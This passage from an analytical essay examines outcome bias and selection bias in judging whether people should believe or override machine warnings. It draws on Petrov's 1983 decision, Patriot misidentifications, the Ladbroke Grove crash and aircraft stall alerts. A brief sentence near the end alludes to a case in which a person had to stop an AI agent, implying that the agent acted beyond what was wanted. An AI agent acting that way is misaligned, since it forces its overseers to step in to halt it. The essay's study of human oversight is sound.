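Individual cases cannot show how often people believe, doubt or halt a machine. Knowing that two aircraft were wrongly destroyed is not enough to calculate the rate at which Patriot crews accepted false classifications, because the calculation also requires the number of those they rejected. Similarly, Petrov's decision does not show how often officers doubt missile warnings.

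### How the outcome changes the judgement

People who know how an event ended tend to judge the decision by its result. The table takes four of the report's cases and reverses what was true, while keeping the person's choice the same.

| Person's choice | What happened | If the truth had been the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov reports the warning as false | No missiles were coming | The Soviet Union loses some of its warning time before a real attack |
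| Patriot crew fires at the symbol | They kill two allies | They destroy a missile aimed at them |
| Signaller waits for the train to stop | It does not stop | A ninth overrun ends safely |
| New York captain believes the stall warning | He destroys a sound aircraft | He may save one that could not fly |

If the attack had been real, an inquiry into Petrov's decision would have found that he thought the chance of an attack was about 50%, yet told his commander that the alarm was false. It would also have found that he counted the lack of radar detections as evidence before the radars could have detected a missile. It would probably have called his belief that wars begin with massive strikes a dangerous assumption, because an enemy might fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts. These criticisms apply equally to what he did in 1983, and they seem less important only because no missiles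 arrived.

Petrov's choice can still be defended without relying on the outcome. If he had dismissed a real attack, the radars could still have given Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, whereas confirming a false one might have helped to start a nuclear war. At 50/50 odds, that difference favours doubting the alarm, as it would in the simulated nuclear crisis. It might have been better still to report that he was unsure and that the radars would soon settle the matter, if his superiors would have waited. If Dvorkin was right that they would have waited whatever he reported, Petrov's decision mattered less than its fame suggests.

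The second problem is selection, because people retell some cases and never hear of others. Suppose 100 officers faced Petrov's evidence, half of them during real attacks, and all reported a false alarm. Fifty would be right. If only those 50 became famous, doubting the machine would seem to work every time, although it worked no better than chance.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes false warnings of Soviet missile attacks in the United States in 1979 and 1980. US bomber and missile crews took some alert measures, but no war followed. This suggests that a system with further checks can avoid disaster even when an operator wrongly believes an alarm.

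Accident inquiries select cases in the other direction, because they begin with a bad outcome and so mostly study choices that failed. Few people would have examined the signaller's 18 seconds if the train had stopped, and the eight earlier drivers who stopped attracted much less attention than the one who did not. The earlier Lion Air crew's response became important evidence largely because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Yue's story spread partly because her job was to make AI systems safe. Someone who stopped an agent with one message would have had little reason to post about it.

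To learn whether waiting at Ladbroke Grove was usually wise, investigators would need to examine every train that passed a red signal there or at similar signals, including those that stopped safely. They would record, for each train, how long the signaller waited, what the signaller could see and how much time remained. People who did not know the outcomes could then judge each response. With enough cases, investigators could also estimate how often waiting was wise, which they cannot do from a single accident.
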